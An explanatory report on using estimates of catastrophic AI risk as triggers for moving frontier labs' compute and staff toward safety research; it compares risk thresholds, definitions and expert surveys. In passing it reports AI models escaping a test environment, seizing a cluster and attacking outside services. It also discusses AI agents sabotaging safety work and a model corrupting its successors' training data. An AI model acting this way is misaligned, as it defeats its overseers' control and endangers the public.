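# Using estimates of catastrophic risk to decide when AI research should shift toward safety

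## The idea of a risk estimate as a trigger

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) spend part of their research effort on making models more capable and part on making them safe. Each company mostly uses its own judgment to decide the split. One proposal would replace some of that judgment with a rule. The company, or its regulator, would commit in advance to move staff, computing power and AI research agents toward safety once the estimated probability of a catastrophe passed a set level. A risk estimate here means a probability, or a range of probabilities, that a defined catastrophe happens within a defined period, such as a 1% chance that humans irreversibly lose control over AI within a year.

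The rule would bind frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Legal definitions tend to be based on computing power. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties.

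### Safety research, capabilities research and the agents that do both

Capabilities research trains stronger models and looks for better ways of training them. Safety research tries to make models less likely to cause harm. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) includes in safety research alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), and testing. Capabilities research, safety research, and the paid work of answering customers' requests all need compute, the specialized chips and data centers on which models run, and a chip used for one of them can't be used for the others at the same time.

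The safety share is the fraction of a developer's research effort, human and automated, that goes to making AI safe. It excludes the compute that serves customers, which matters when comparing proposals. A companion paper, Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), assumes that a lab at full speed puts 50% of its compute into capabilities research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers, which makes the safety share about 9% (5/55). *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of draft regulations from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests minimums of 70% for customers and 25% for safety. At those minimums, 5% is left for capabilities and the safety share is 83% (25/30). OpenAI's 2023 pledge, which Gan recalls, used a different base. The company promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent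 AI.

Classifying a project as safety or capabilities research is harder than these percentages suggest. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and easier to sell. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture, and doubts that a regulator who knows less than the company could separate the two. It proposes that a company publish the code and results of whatever it counts as safety work, with limited exceptions, so that competitors would get any capabilities advance hidden there. But the company might then keep its best production code out of the experiments, and the safety work would lose some of its relevance.

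Until recently, no developer could have changed its safety share quickly, even if it had promised to. Hiring an interpretability team takes months, and an engineer who has spent years speeding up training runs needs time to become an alignment researcher. Automated research labor, meaning research done by AI agents, loosens this constraint. Agents are running copies of a model, and how much work they do depends on how many chips they have. The think tank IFP describes a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97% performance improvement, against 23% for two human researchers with a similar budget of five to seven days. Anthropic, in a filing that Gan quotes, calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development and customers. A developer could therefore plausibly raise its safety share within days by giving agents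 different problems and reallocating chips.

People would still need to choose the problems and check the answers. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, predicts that safety researchers will shift from carrying out projects to directing many automated researchers. If so, quadrupling the number of agents may increase the number of trustworthy findings by much less than a factor of four.

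### What a trigger has to specify

A trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, that requires someone to act when a signal reaches a certain level. It specifies the signal, the level, the response, and the person who decides. It can also include, as a fifth part, a condition for ending the response.

Most existing rules use capability thresholds, which are triggered by what a model can do. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, discusses "if-then commitments" of this type, under which a developer whose model has a certain capability must have certain protections in place, delaying deployment or further development if necessary. One of his examples is the ability to walk a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction. A risk threshold instead states the limit as a probability of a given harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds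 for frontier AI*, offer as a template that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points.

Equally capable models can pose different risks. Suppose two developers have models equally able to help a would-be poisoner, but one has released its model to everybody while the other allows access only to vetted laboratories. Both models have crossed the same capability threshold, yet the risk differs because it also depends on who can reach the model, what they want, and how well society has prepared. Capability thresholds are still the usual choice. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, says this is because capabilities are easier to test for than risk is to estimate. Koessler and her co-authors consider risk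 thresholds more principled, but they also advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now.

The level needs a unit of time, because a figure without one is easy to misread. The AI Futures Project uses a cap of 1% existential risk per company per month as its example, which compounds to about 11% a year for each company.

The same proposal gives outside assessors employee-level access to each company, averages their estimates with fixed weights, and leaves enforcement to the government. IFP comes closest to proposing that research effort move when a risk estimate is too high. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to draft guidelines with thresholds for unacceptable risk from automated AI research. A breach would "trigger consideration" of moving researchers and compute toward safety research, toward society's defenses, or toward wider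 use of existing AI. It would not require any of these shifts, and IFP says it is not asking companies or the government to commit to any particular set of guidelines.

The part of a trigger rule most easily forgotten is how the response ends. Gan models a risk ceiling under which a lab that reaches the limit slows down just enough to stay there and moves the freed compute into safety research. The response then eases automatically as safety knowledge accumulates. A rule that makes one large shift doesn't ease this way, so it needs an explicit condition for ending the shift.

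### How a shift of effort differs from other responses

A pause stops capabilities research. Whether it helps safety research depends on where the compute goes. The simplest pause on the AI Futures Project's list would use all the compute to serve customers, leaving none for research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a pause during which safety research continues. A shift in the share of research devoted to safety, by contrast, keeps both kinds of research going and changes the proportion.

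Withholding a release keeps a model from the public but lets the developer keep using it internally, including for research on its successor. That leaves considerable danger. According to IFP, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment in July 2026, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services.

A new safeguard is a protection around a particular model, such as a filter on dangerous requests or tighter security for the files that contain it. It is an option only when somebody already knows how to build it. Karnofsky pointed out in 2024 that getting models to refuse harmful requests reliably was still unsolved, and that the science of detecting and controlling power-seeking behavior in models was young. Moving effort into safety research is a response for cases where the needed safeguard does not exist yet. Its weakness is delay, since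 the research protects nobody until it produces something usable.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips for research and uses 10% of them for safety. It promises to raise that share to 40% once the estimated risk of catastrophe passes 1% a year. When this trigger is reached, safety research goes from 10,000 chips to 40,000, and capabilities research drops from 90,000 to 60,000.

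That quadruples the compute for safety and cuts the compute for capabilities by a third. If research speed varies with the square root of compute, as Gan's scenario assumes, capabilities research would still run at about 82% of its former speed. Compute also doubles every six months in the scenario. If the developer's research chips grew at that rate and it kept the 60-40 split, capabilities research would be back to 90,000 chips after about three and a half months. A trigger meant to slow the frontier substantially would need a higher share for safety or a cap on the absolute amount of capabilities compute.

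The promise as worded also doesn't specify whose estimate counts, who must declare that the level has been passed, or when the higher safety share can end. The estimate could come from the company's own safety team, an outside panel, or whichever gave the lower figure that quarter. If the share fell back to 10% whenever the estimate dipped under 1%, the developer could end up switching back and forth, as more safety work lowered the estimate, the agents returned to capabilities, and the estimate rose again. A sturdier version might have an outside panel report every quarter, require the chief executive to make the change within two weeks, and keep the higher share until two reports in a row were below 0.5%.

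### The case in six premises

The argument for using a risk estimate as a trigger rests on six premises. If they all hold, the trigger is a good idea, but each is open to doubt.

1. *Safety effort should follow danger.* It seems natural to spend more on protection when the threat is greater. But the best time to do research is when it will do the most good, and that may be earlier. In the model of Gan, safety knowledge protects every later stage of development, so under his baseline assumptions a lab should do proportionally more of the work near the start. A trigger that waits for danger to show could miss that period. The AI Futures Project leans the other way: it thinks time gained late is worth more, because smarter AI systems will be around to help with the research.

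2. *A probability measures danger more directly than a capability test does.* A probability of harm takes in the likelihood of misuse and the strength of defenses, which a capability test leaves out. It also puts different dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, on one scale. Koessler and colleagues make both points. Nobody observes the probability, though. Assessors infer it, in large part from capability tests, with further assumptions on top. The number refers to the right thing while resting on much the same evidence.

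3. *Someone can estimate that probability well enough.* Aviation regulators have records of past failures to work from. The Frontier Model Forum notes that frontier AI lacks such a history, may fail in ways nobody has seen, and interacts with society in ways that are hard to model. The evaluation organization METR has published a risk report on frontier companies' models, but, as the AI Futures Project observes, it contains no quantitative estimates. How accurate is accurate enough depends on the rule: the invented developer needs to know which side of 1% it is on, which is a hard thing to know if honest estimates run from 0.1% to 10%.

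4. *Those who make the estimate will report it honestly.* Fixing the level in advance stops a company from deciding, with a finished model in hand, that the risk it poses happens to be acceptable. The same move shifts the pressure onto the estimate. Once 1.1% costs a developer a third of its capabilities compute and 0.9% costs it nothing, it has a strong reason to find 0.9%. Koessler and her co-authors list this incentive among the arguments against risk thresholds. Outside assessors help, but the AI Futures Project expects companies to lean on them too, and says it is difficult to build an institution that can withstand it.

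5. *Someone can justify a particular level.* Any figure trades possible deaths against the benefits of better AI and the cost of delay, with large uncertainty about all of them. It also raises the question of whose figure it is. The 166 experts who answered the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. Feasibility can creep in as well. The AI Futures Project worked back to its 1% a month from what the United States might achieve while staying ahead of China, which is a different matter from what the public would tolerate.

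6. *Moving the effort would lower the risk.* Extra compute might go to work that is safety research in name only. The agents doing it might themselves be untrustworthy: the essay *AI for AI safety* lists sabotage by the AI systems among its most serious concerns about relying on their labor, along with failures to evaluate their output. Even with honest agents and real safety projects, nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research buys. Gan has to assume a value. In his scenario a lab that put all its compute into safety would halve the danger every 2.9 months, and would need at least 17 months to bring the most advanced model under a ceiling of roughly 1% a month. If the research were half as productive, the same reduction would take almost three years.

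## What the stated probability refers to

A promise to move research toward safety once the risk of catastrophe passes 1% a year doesn't specify which harms count as a catastrophe, over what period, from whose AI, compared with what, or how people are assumed to respond. Two assessors who agree on every fact about a model can still report very different probabilities if they assume different answers to these questions. Public arguments about AI usually start with the number, whereas older industries settle such questions early. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes standard risk management as having an organization set the scope, context and criteria for acceptable risk before anyone analyzes likelihood.

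### Which harm

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited researchers in AI, has put the risk from AI at both 10% and more than 50%. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying that he would tell governments there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years, and as putting "the existential threat" above 50% in April 2024. Only the 10% estimate has a stated period, and many people use "existential" for outcomes that humans survive, such as a permanent loss of control over their future. Hinton may have changed his mind, or he may have been talking about two different things.

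Formal definitions differ even more. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at a single incident in which a frontier model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of a few listed ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Forecasting surveys have used a far higher threshold, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today means over 800 million people. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, gives no number. It uses the term in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic addresses SB 53's definition in separate compliance documents,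 so the company uses "catastrophic risk" in two senses.

A pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 shows how much these definitions of catastrophe differ. Anthropic uses that scale in its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. COVID-19 killed well under 1% of humanity. A similar pandemic, started with a model's help, would exceed SB 53's threshold for deaths by a factor of more than 100,000 but fall far short of the surveys' 10%. It would probably count as destabilizing global systems, but assessors could reasonably disagree. If they did, averaging their estimates would combine answers to different questions.

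The thresholds are roughly nested, since an AI disaster that kills a tenth of humanity also kills more than 50 people. A 1% trigger tied to SB 53's definition would therefore be reached much earlier than one tied to mass death. Loss of control doesn't fit on this scale, because it need not kill anyone when it happens. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). An assessor who counts only deaths would miss such a loss until it was too late for research to help.

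### Which period

A risk stated for one period can be converted to another using the chance that no catastrophe happens. If the risk over ten years is 10%, the chance of getting through all ten is 90%. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of getting through any one year is the tenth root of 0.9, or 0.9895, so the annual risk is about 1.05%. In general, a risk P over T years is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T) a year. Dividing P by T gives nearly the same answer when the risk is small, but the result is too low when the risk is large. For example, a 50% risk over ten years is 6.7% a year, while dividing gives 5%.

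Hinton's estimate of 10% over 20 years is equivalent to a risk of 0.53% a year. The AI Futures Project's cap of 1% a month would compound to a 70% risk over ten years if a company stayed at the cap throughout.

These results assume a constant rate, but people who worry about AI mostly expect the danger to grow as models improve. Suppose instead that the annual risk roughly doubles every year and the ten-year total is still 10%. The table gives the risk in each year if no catastrophe has happened before then.

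| Year | Constant rate | Doubling each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 1.05% | 0.08% |
| 7 | 1.05% | 0.66% |
| 8 | 1.05% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 1.05% | 5.1% |

A trigger set at 1% a year is met immediately in the constant case and in year eight in the doubling case. So nobody can tell from a ten-year figure alone whether an annual limit has been passed. The assessor has to estimate the annual risk directly, or at least describe how it changes over the ten years.

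Forecasters who estimate the risk for a given period also need to specify what has to happen within it. One of the dangers Anthropic lists is sabotage by an AI system that irreversibly raises the odds of a *later* global catastrophe. For example, a model used inside a company in 2027 might corrupt the training data of its successors, which then cause harm in 2031. An estimate for 2027 that counts only harm suffered that year would leave this out, even though 2027 is when somebody could have prevented it. If the estimate is meant to trigger a shift toward safety research, it is more sensible to date a catastrophe by its point of no return than by when the harm occurs.

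### Whose AI, and compared with what

Risk assessments have covered a single model, several companies' AI systems, and AI as a whole. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered whether that model's autonomous actions might contribute to serious harm later. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally over four weeks. Statements about human extinction usually refer to all AI, including models that nobody has built yet.

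Small risks from single companies add up. If four companies each stayed exactly at the AI Futures Project's figure of 1% a month, and their risks were independent, their combined risk would be about 38% a year.

The companies' risks don't simply add up when their models are substitutes for one another, and absolute and marginal risk then differ. Absolute risk is the whole risk from a system after safeguards, whatever other developers do. Marginal risk is what one developer adds to the risk that other developers' systems already cause. Suppose five developers sell models that are equally useful for planning a biological attack. Each model on its own carries a 1.5% risk per year, but the risk with all five on sale is only 2%, because most would-be attackers need just one. If one developer withdrew its model, attackers would switch to another, and the risk might fall to 1.9%. Each developer's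 absolute risk would then be 1.5% and its marginal risk 0.1 percentage points. A 1% trigger based on absolute risk would make all five act, while one based on marginal risk would make none of them act and leave the risk at 2%.

Anthropic has a serious argument for looking at marginal risk anyway. Its earlier policy committed it to reduce its own models' absolute risk to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors did. It dropped this commitment, arguing that if one developer pauses and others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. It still promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk. If an argument based on marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, its board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve.

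Anthropic describes marginal analysis as taking into account the risks "unavoidably" posed by other AI systems, and the word "unavoidably" is the weak point. In the example above, each of the five developers can call the risk from the other four unavoidable, but the risk is unavoidable only because all five do this.

The competitive argument is also weaker against shifting research toward safety than against pausing, because the developer loses less ground to competitors. If it publishes what it learns, it can also lower the risk from competitors' models, and an estimate of its own marginal risk leaves out that benefit. Absolute risk is therefore the better signal for when to shift research, with the marginal figure published next to it.

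### Hubinger's 10% and Anthropic's "low"

These distinctions matter for reading two statements that came out of Anthropic in the late summer of 2026. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Hall, 2026, *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in public that Coxon was right. In his post, which *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) quotes in full, he put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A month earlier, Anthropic had raised its rating of the misalignment risk of its models from "very low" to "low" (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic sees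 AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*).

The rating, from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), covers much less than Hubinger's figure. The blog post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic was rating the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior by two models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2, after allowing for safeguards. Anthropic assessed biological weapons and automated AI research separately. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the rating covers future models only to the extent that present ones could corrupt them.

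| | Hubinger's figure | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Death of all humans | Expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior |
| Period | The next decade | The situation as of July 15, 2026 |
| Source | AI in general, including future models | Mythos 5 and Model 2 |
| Absolute or marginal | Absolute | Absolute |
| Assumed response | Not stated | Anthropic's own safeguards |

Both statements can be right. In the doubling case above, the risk is 0.01% in the first year, which most people would call low, and 10% over the decade. Hubinger apparently sees no conflict, since Maxwell reports that he considers the risk from existing models low. The statements would conflict only if Anthropic's rating also covered the next ten years' models, or if Hubinger had meant today's models. Even though the statements are compatible, that isn't evidence that either is accurate. Mowshowitz accepts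 "low" as a label for the present risk but thinks Anthropic's list of ways things could go wrong is too short to support much confidence.

A trigger stated as a probability couldn't use Anthropic's rating directly, because the rating measures expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A 1-in-100 chance of a thousand deaths and a 1-in-100,000 chance of a million deaths both come to ten expected deaths, but the first probability is 1% and the second is 0.001%.

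A rating of the risk from present models is the right input for deciding whether those models need tighter safeguards. It's a poor input for deciding when to move researchers to safety, because research takes time to produce results, and a developer that waited for its current models to become dangerous would start the research when it already needed the results. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Someone who looked only at the risk level would have seen no reason to act.

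Hubinger's figure does look ahead, but it covers AI worldwide over ten years, and no single developer could lower it by moving its own staff to safety work. It is also one person's judgment, with no account of how the deaths would occur. A usable signal would lie between the two, perhaps the probability that models a developer trains or uses over the next two years cause a harm above a stated size, or make one irreversible. Mowshowitz wants future risk reports to include such projections. A two-year figure can't be calculated from a ten-year one without assuming how the risk changes over time. Hubinger's 10% implies about 2.1% over the next two years if the rate is constant, but 0.03% if the risk doubles annually.

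### When the estimate assumes the remedy

Maxwell summarizes Hubinger (last row of the table) as seeing a 10% chance of extinction "without proper safeguards", but Hubinger's post has no such condition. If 10% were the chance without safeguards, and there were even odds that fully effective ones would arrive in time, the overall chance would be 5%, half of what a reader of Hubinger's post would take it to be.

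For a trigger, an unstated assumption of this kind can be worse than confusing, because the estimate is supposed to bring about the response it assumes. Suppose the invented developer's 1% limit applies to the risk over two years, and the true risk is 3% if its safety share stays at 10% and 0.4% if the share rises to 40%. An assessor who trusts the company to keep its promise expects the shift and reports 0.4%. That is below 1%, so the shift doesn't happen, and the real risk is 3%. If she reports 3% instead, the shift happens and the real risk is 0.4%. Both reports turn out wrong, and so would any other, because a number above 1% leads to a risk of 0.4% and a number below 1% leads to a risk of 3%.

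Partial trust doesn't solve this. An assessor who thinks the shift has a 50% chance of happening will report a risk of 1.7%, which sets off the trigger, but one who thinks it has an 80% chance will report 0.92%, which doesn't. The more credible the promise is, the less likely the company is to have to keep it. This problem arises only if the shift would bring the risk under 1%, because otherwise the estimate is above the threshold whatever the assessor assumes.

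This mistake can happen even when no policy contains a written trigger. A forecaster may give a low figure because she expects governments to step in after the first serious accident, and officials may then take that figure as a reason not to step in. Anthropic's policy allows a smaller version of the same mistake, since its Risk Reports can describe safeguards that the company plans to introduce shortly as well as those already in place. Anthropic commits to keep its practice in line with these descriptions or to report noteworthy deviations. This limits the damage, but a deviation would be reported after the risk had already been taken.

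The usual remedy is to ask for the probability of catastrophe over the next two years if the present allocation of research continues. In the example the answer is 3%, which sets off the trigger. The resulting shift in research doesn't make the assessor wrong, because she never predicted that the allocation would stay the same. Some central banks handle a similar problem by publishing inflation forecasts that assume an unchanged interest rate. However, nobody can check the assessor's estimate once the company has acted on it, because the allocation it assumed is no longer in place.

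"Present allocation" needs a definition too. It could mean a constant 10% share of the company's compute or a constant 10,000 chips. These are equal today, but if the company's compute doubles every six months, a 10% share would be 40,000 chips after a year. The assessor should also hold fixed only what the rule would change. If she assumes that regulators, competitors and the company's security team won't change what they do either, she will overstate the risk, and the trigger will go off too early.

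The condition causes trouble again when the company has to decide whether to end the response. Once the safety share is 40%, an assessor who assumes that the present allocation continues will report a risk of 0.4%. If the rule ends the shift after two reports below 0.5%, the company returns to a 10% share as soon as the second one arrives, even if the risk at that share is still 3%. To decide whether it can safely return, the company needs the estimate for a 10% share. So assessors should give two figures every time, one for the ordinary share and one for the raised share. The company should use the ordinary-share figure to decide both when to start the shift and when to end it. The difference between the two figures is the assessors' estimate of how much the extra research reduces the risk. If they put the risk at 3% with the ordinary share and 2.9% with the raised one, the company should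 look for a different response.

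## Estimates from expert judgement and why they differ so much

There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so the usual way to estimate the probability of one is to ask knowledgeable people, a method researchers call expert elicitation. When experts aren't all asked the same question, their figures are hard to combine. The notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) list two more estimates alongside Hubinger's 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Members of a panel all answer the same question, but their estimates can still differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

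### From a panel to a number

The organizers first decide which kinds of expertise count, send invitations, and form a panel from whoever accepts. Then they write the question, which must specify the harm, the period, and what panelists should assume about the world. Each panelist answers privately, so that nobody follows the most senior person. In many elicitations, the organizers then share the answers and the reasons for them, usually without names, and let panelists revise their answers. Finally, they publish a summary figure, most often the median, which has half of the answers above it and half below.

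Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a version of this procedure called the Delphi method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, taking 272 experts through three rounds in late 2025. According to the project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included professors, government policymakers, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and risk managers from banks and other large companies. Anonymity reduces the influence of status and conformity. Exchanging reasons clears up disagreements that arise only because people read a definition differently, so any disagreement left after the last round is more likely to be real.

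A median can hide how much experts disagree. Suppose seven panelists answer 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 30%. The median is 1% and the mean is 6.4%, but the answers span a factor of 300. If the most worried panelist goes from 30% to 90%, the median stays at 1%. But if the person at 0.1% drops out and someone at 10% joins, the median triples to 3%, although nobody has changed their mind.

### LEAP's figures for 2026

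The recent figures best suited to a trigger come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute. LEAP surveys AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-run predictions). It defines "expert" broadly. The 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 research staff from policy think tanks.

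Wave 9 ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. Panelists estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity within five years. They did so for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

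| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress raises the estimated risk by 2030 more than twelvefold, and the risk by 2050 or 2100 roughly fivefold. The institute describes the effect as a roughly fivefold increase, but the years before 2030 matter most to a developer deciding what its researchers should do now.

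In the rapid scenario, a 1% risk by the end of 2030 is about 0.2% a year. The implied rate is also about 0.2% a year from 2030 to 2050, and about 0.1% in the second half of the century. These conversions are rough because the median expert for one date may not be the median expert for another. Still, the rates look nothing like a risk that doubles every year. Either the experts expect society to adapt as AI improves, or they didn't think about how their answers for different dates fit together.

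Each row of the table is conditional on one scenario, so a single estimate also depends on how likely each scenario is. If the rapid scenario has a 25% chance and the slow one 75%, the combined estimate is about 0.3% by 2030.

The institute's summary gives no spread around these medians, but it is probably wide. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the total variation in LEAP's earlier forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to the experts' own uncertainty.

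### How the question changes the answer

The Delphi panel's estimates are far higher. Its experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception or skill at weapons design, would lead to a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if organizations and governments took no further measures against AI risks. They put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks that Saeri and colleagues listed.

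Most of this gap probably comes from how catastrophe is defined. In the Delphi study it meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a harm such as the collapse of democratic norms, while in LEAP it means over 800 million deaths. A loss of $100 billion is much easier to imagine than 800 million deaths. Americans and others reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and five years at that rate would total more than $100 billion.

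LEAP's estimates depend heavily on how a catastrophe is defined. In Wave 9 the institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 62%, compared with 1% to 5% for the catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts on this question, so they don't simply give low estimates for every risk.

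Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some panelists may have thought mainly of financial losses and others of deaths, and that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across the 10% line. They also report a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% around the 21.5%. This interval describes only the uncertainty in the panel's average, not the range in which the real risk lies.

Experts can also disagree about what counts as "caused" by AI. If progress is rapid, LEAP's median expert attributes about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI. Panelists who gave AI a larger share argued that it was becoming involved in every other danger, so a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Those who gave it a smaller share treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. Two panelists with the same expectations about pandemics could therefore give different figures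 for AI. Some panelists also gave low figures because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. Those estimates already assume that protective rules will arrive, so it isn't safe to use them to decide when research should shift toward safety.

Organizers sometimes misinterpret the answers to their own questions. Early in LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world looked most like the rapid scenario. The answer was 23%, and the institute at first presented this as the probability of rapid progress. But a panelist who was certain of middling progress, and so gave rapid progress no chance, would still have answered 25% if they expected a quarter of their colleagues to call it rapid. Critics pointed out the error, and the institute corrected its report and the announcement post, *Introducing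 LEAP*.

A question can also be too vague to use as a trigger even when thousands of people answer it. The best-known survey of AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, whose lead describes the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In 2023, 1,321 of its 2,778 respondents answered a question about the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The question has no end date, so nobody can convert the 5% into a risk per year. It also counts disempowerment that leaves everyone alive, which LEAP's definition excludes.

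Narrower questions avoid several of these problems. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters to estimate the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. They also estimated how particular AI capabilities and safeguards would change that risk. Their estimates have a date, a death threshold and stated assumptions, but they cover only one kind of catastrophe.

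### Who answers

Before a public event at Harvard University, the organizers asked the audience a nearly identical version of the researchers' question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% and a median between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' median. The paper attributes the gap partly to self-selection, since people who attend an event about AI risk tend to be worried about it already. AI had also advanced for over two years since the researchers answered, the audience chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and the audience's question contained the word "unimpeded", which may have led some to leave out the effect of regulation.

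Selection also affects surveys of specialists. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers people who attended a 2026 summit on existential security, 59 of whom let the organizers publish their answers. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Readers noted beneath the survey that AI ethics researchers who doubt the idea of existential risk are unlikely to attend such a summit. Many people who think the risk is tiny choose another career, so a panel of those who study it full-time will lean toward high estimates.

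The Expert Survey on Progress in AI has a sounder sample because it invites researchers based on where they publish, not what they think about risk. That makes it the better guide to opinion in the field. But its respondents aren't necessarily experts on catastrophe. Someone who publishes papers on image recognition may know little about how a biological attack would unfold or how a government would respond. Researchers with strong views may also be more likely to accept the invitation.

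A developer could cheaply poll language models, which agree with one another much more than people do. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 models in November 2026. Their median was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk doubts that these are independent judgments, since the models have probably read the published polls, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. The result also depends on which models are polled, since a typical model's estimate rose with price, from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive.

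### What eight weeks of argument changed

If experts disagree because they haven't heard each other's arguments, discussion should bring them together. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this twice.

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts deliberated in four stages, as Hadshar describes. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that, at the end, the experts' median probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 20%, against 9% for the superforecasters. For human extinction, the medians were 6% and 1%. The gap was proportionally wider for extinction from AI this century, which the experts put at about 3% and the superforecasters at roughly a tenth of that. Individual answers varied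 far more than the medians. A reader's analysis beneath the survey of AI safety leaders puts the 5th percentile at about one in a million and the 95th at 37%.

These figures are out of date, partly because they rested on a view of AI progress that has since changed. The tournament's superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as AI that can cheaply replace human labor, by 2070, according to the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AGI by 2050, though the two surveys define AGI differently. Someone who considers AGI unlikely before 2070 has an obvious reason to give a low risk for this century.

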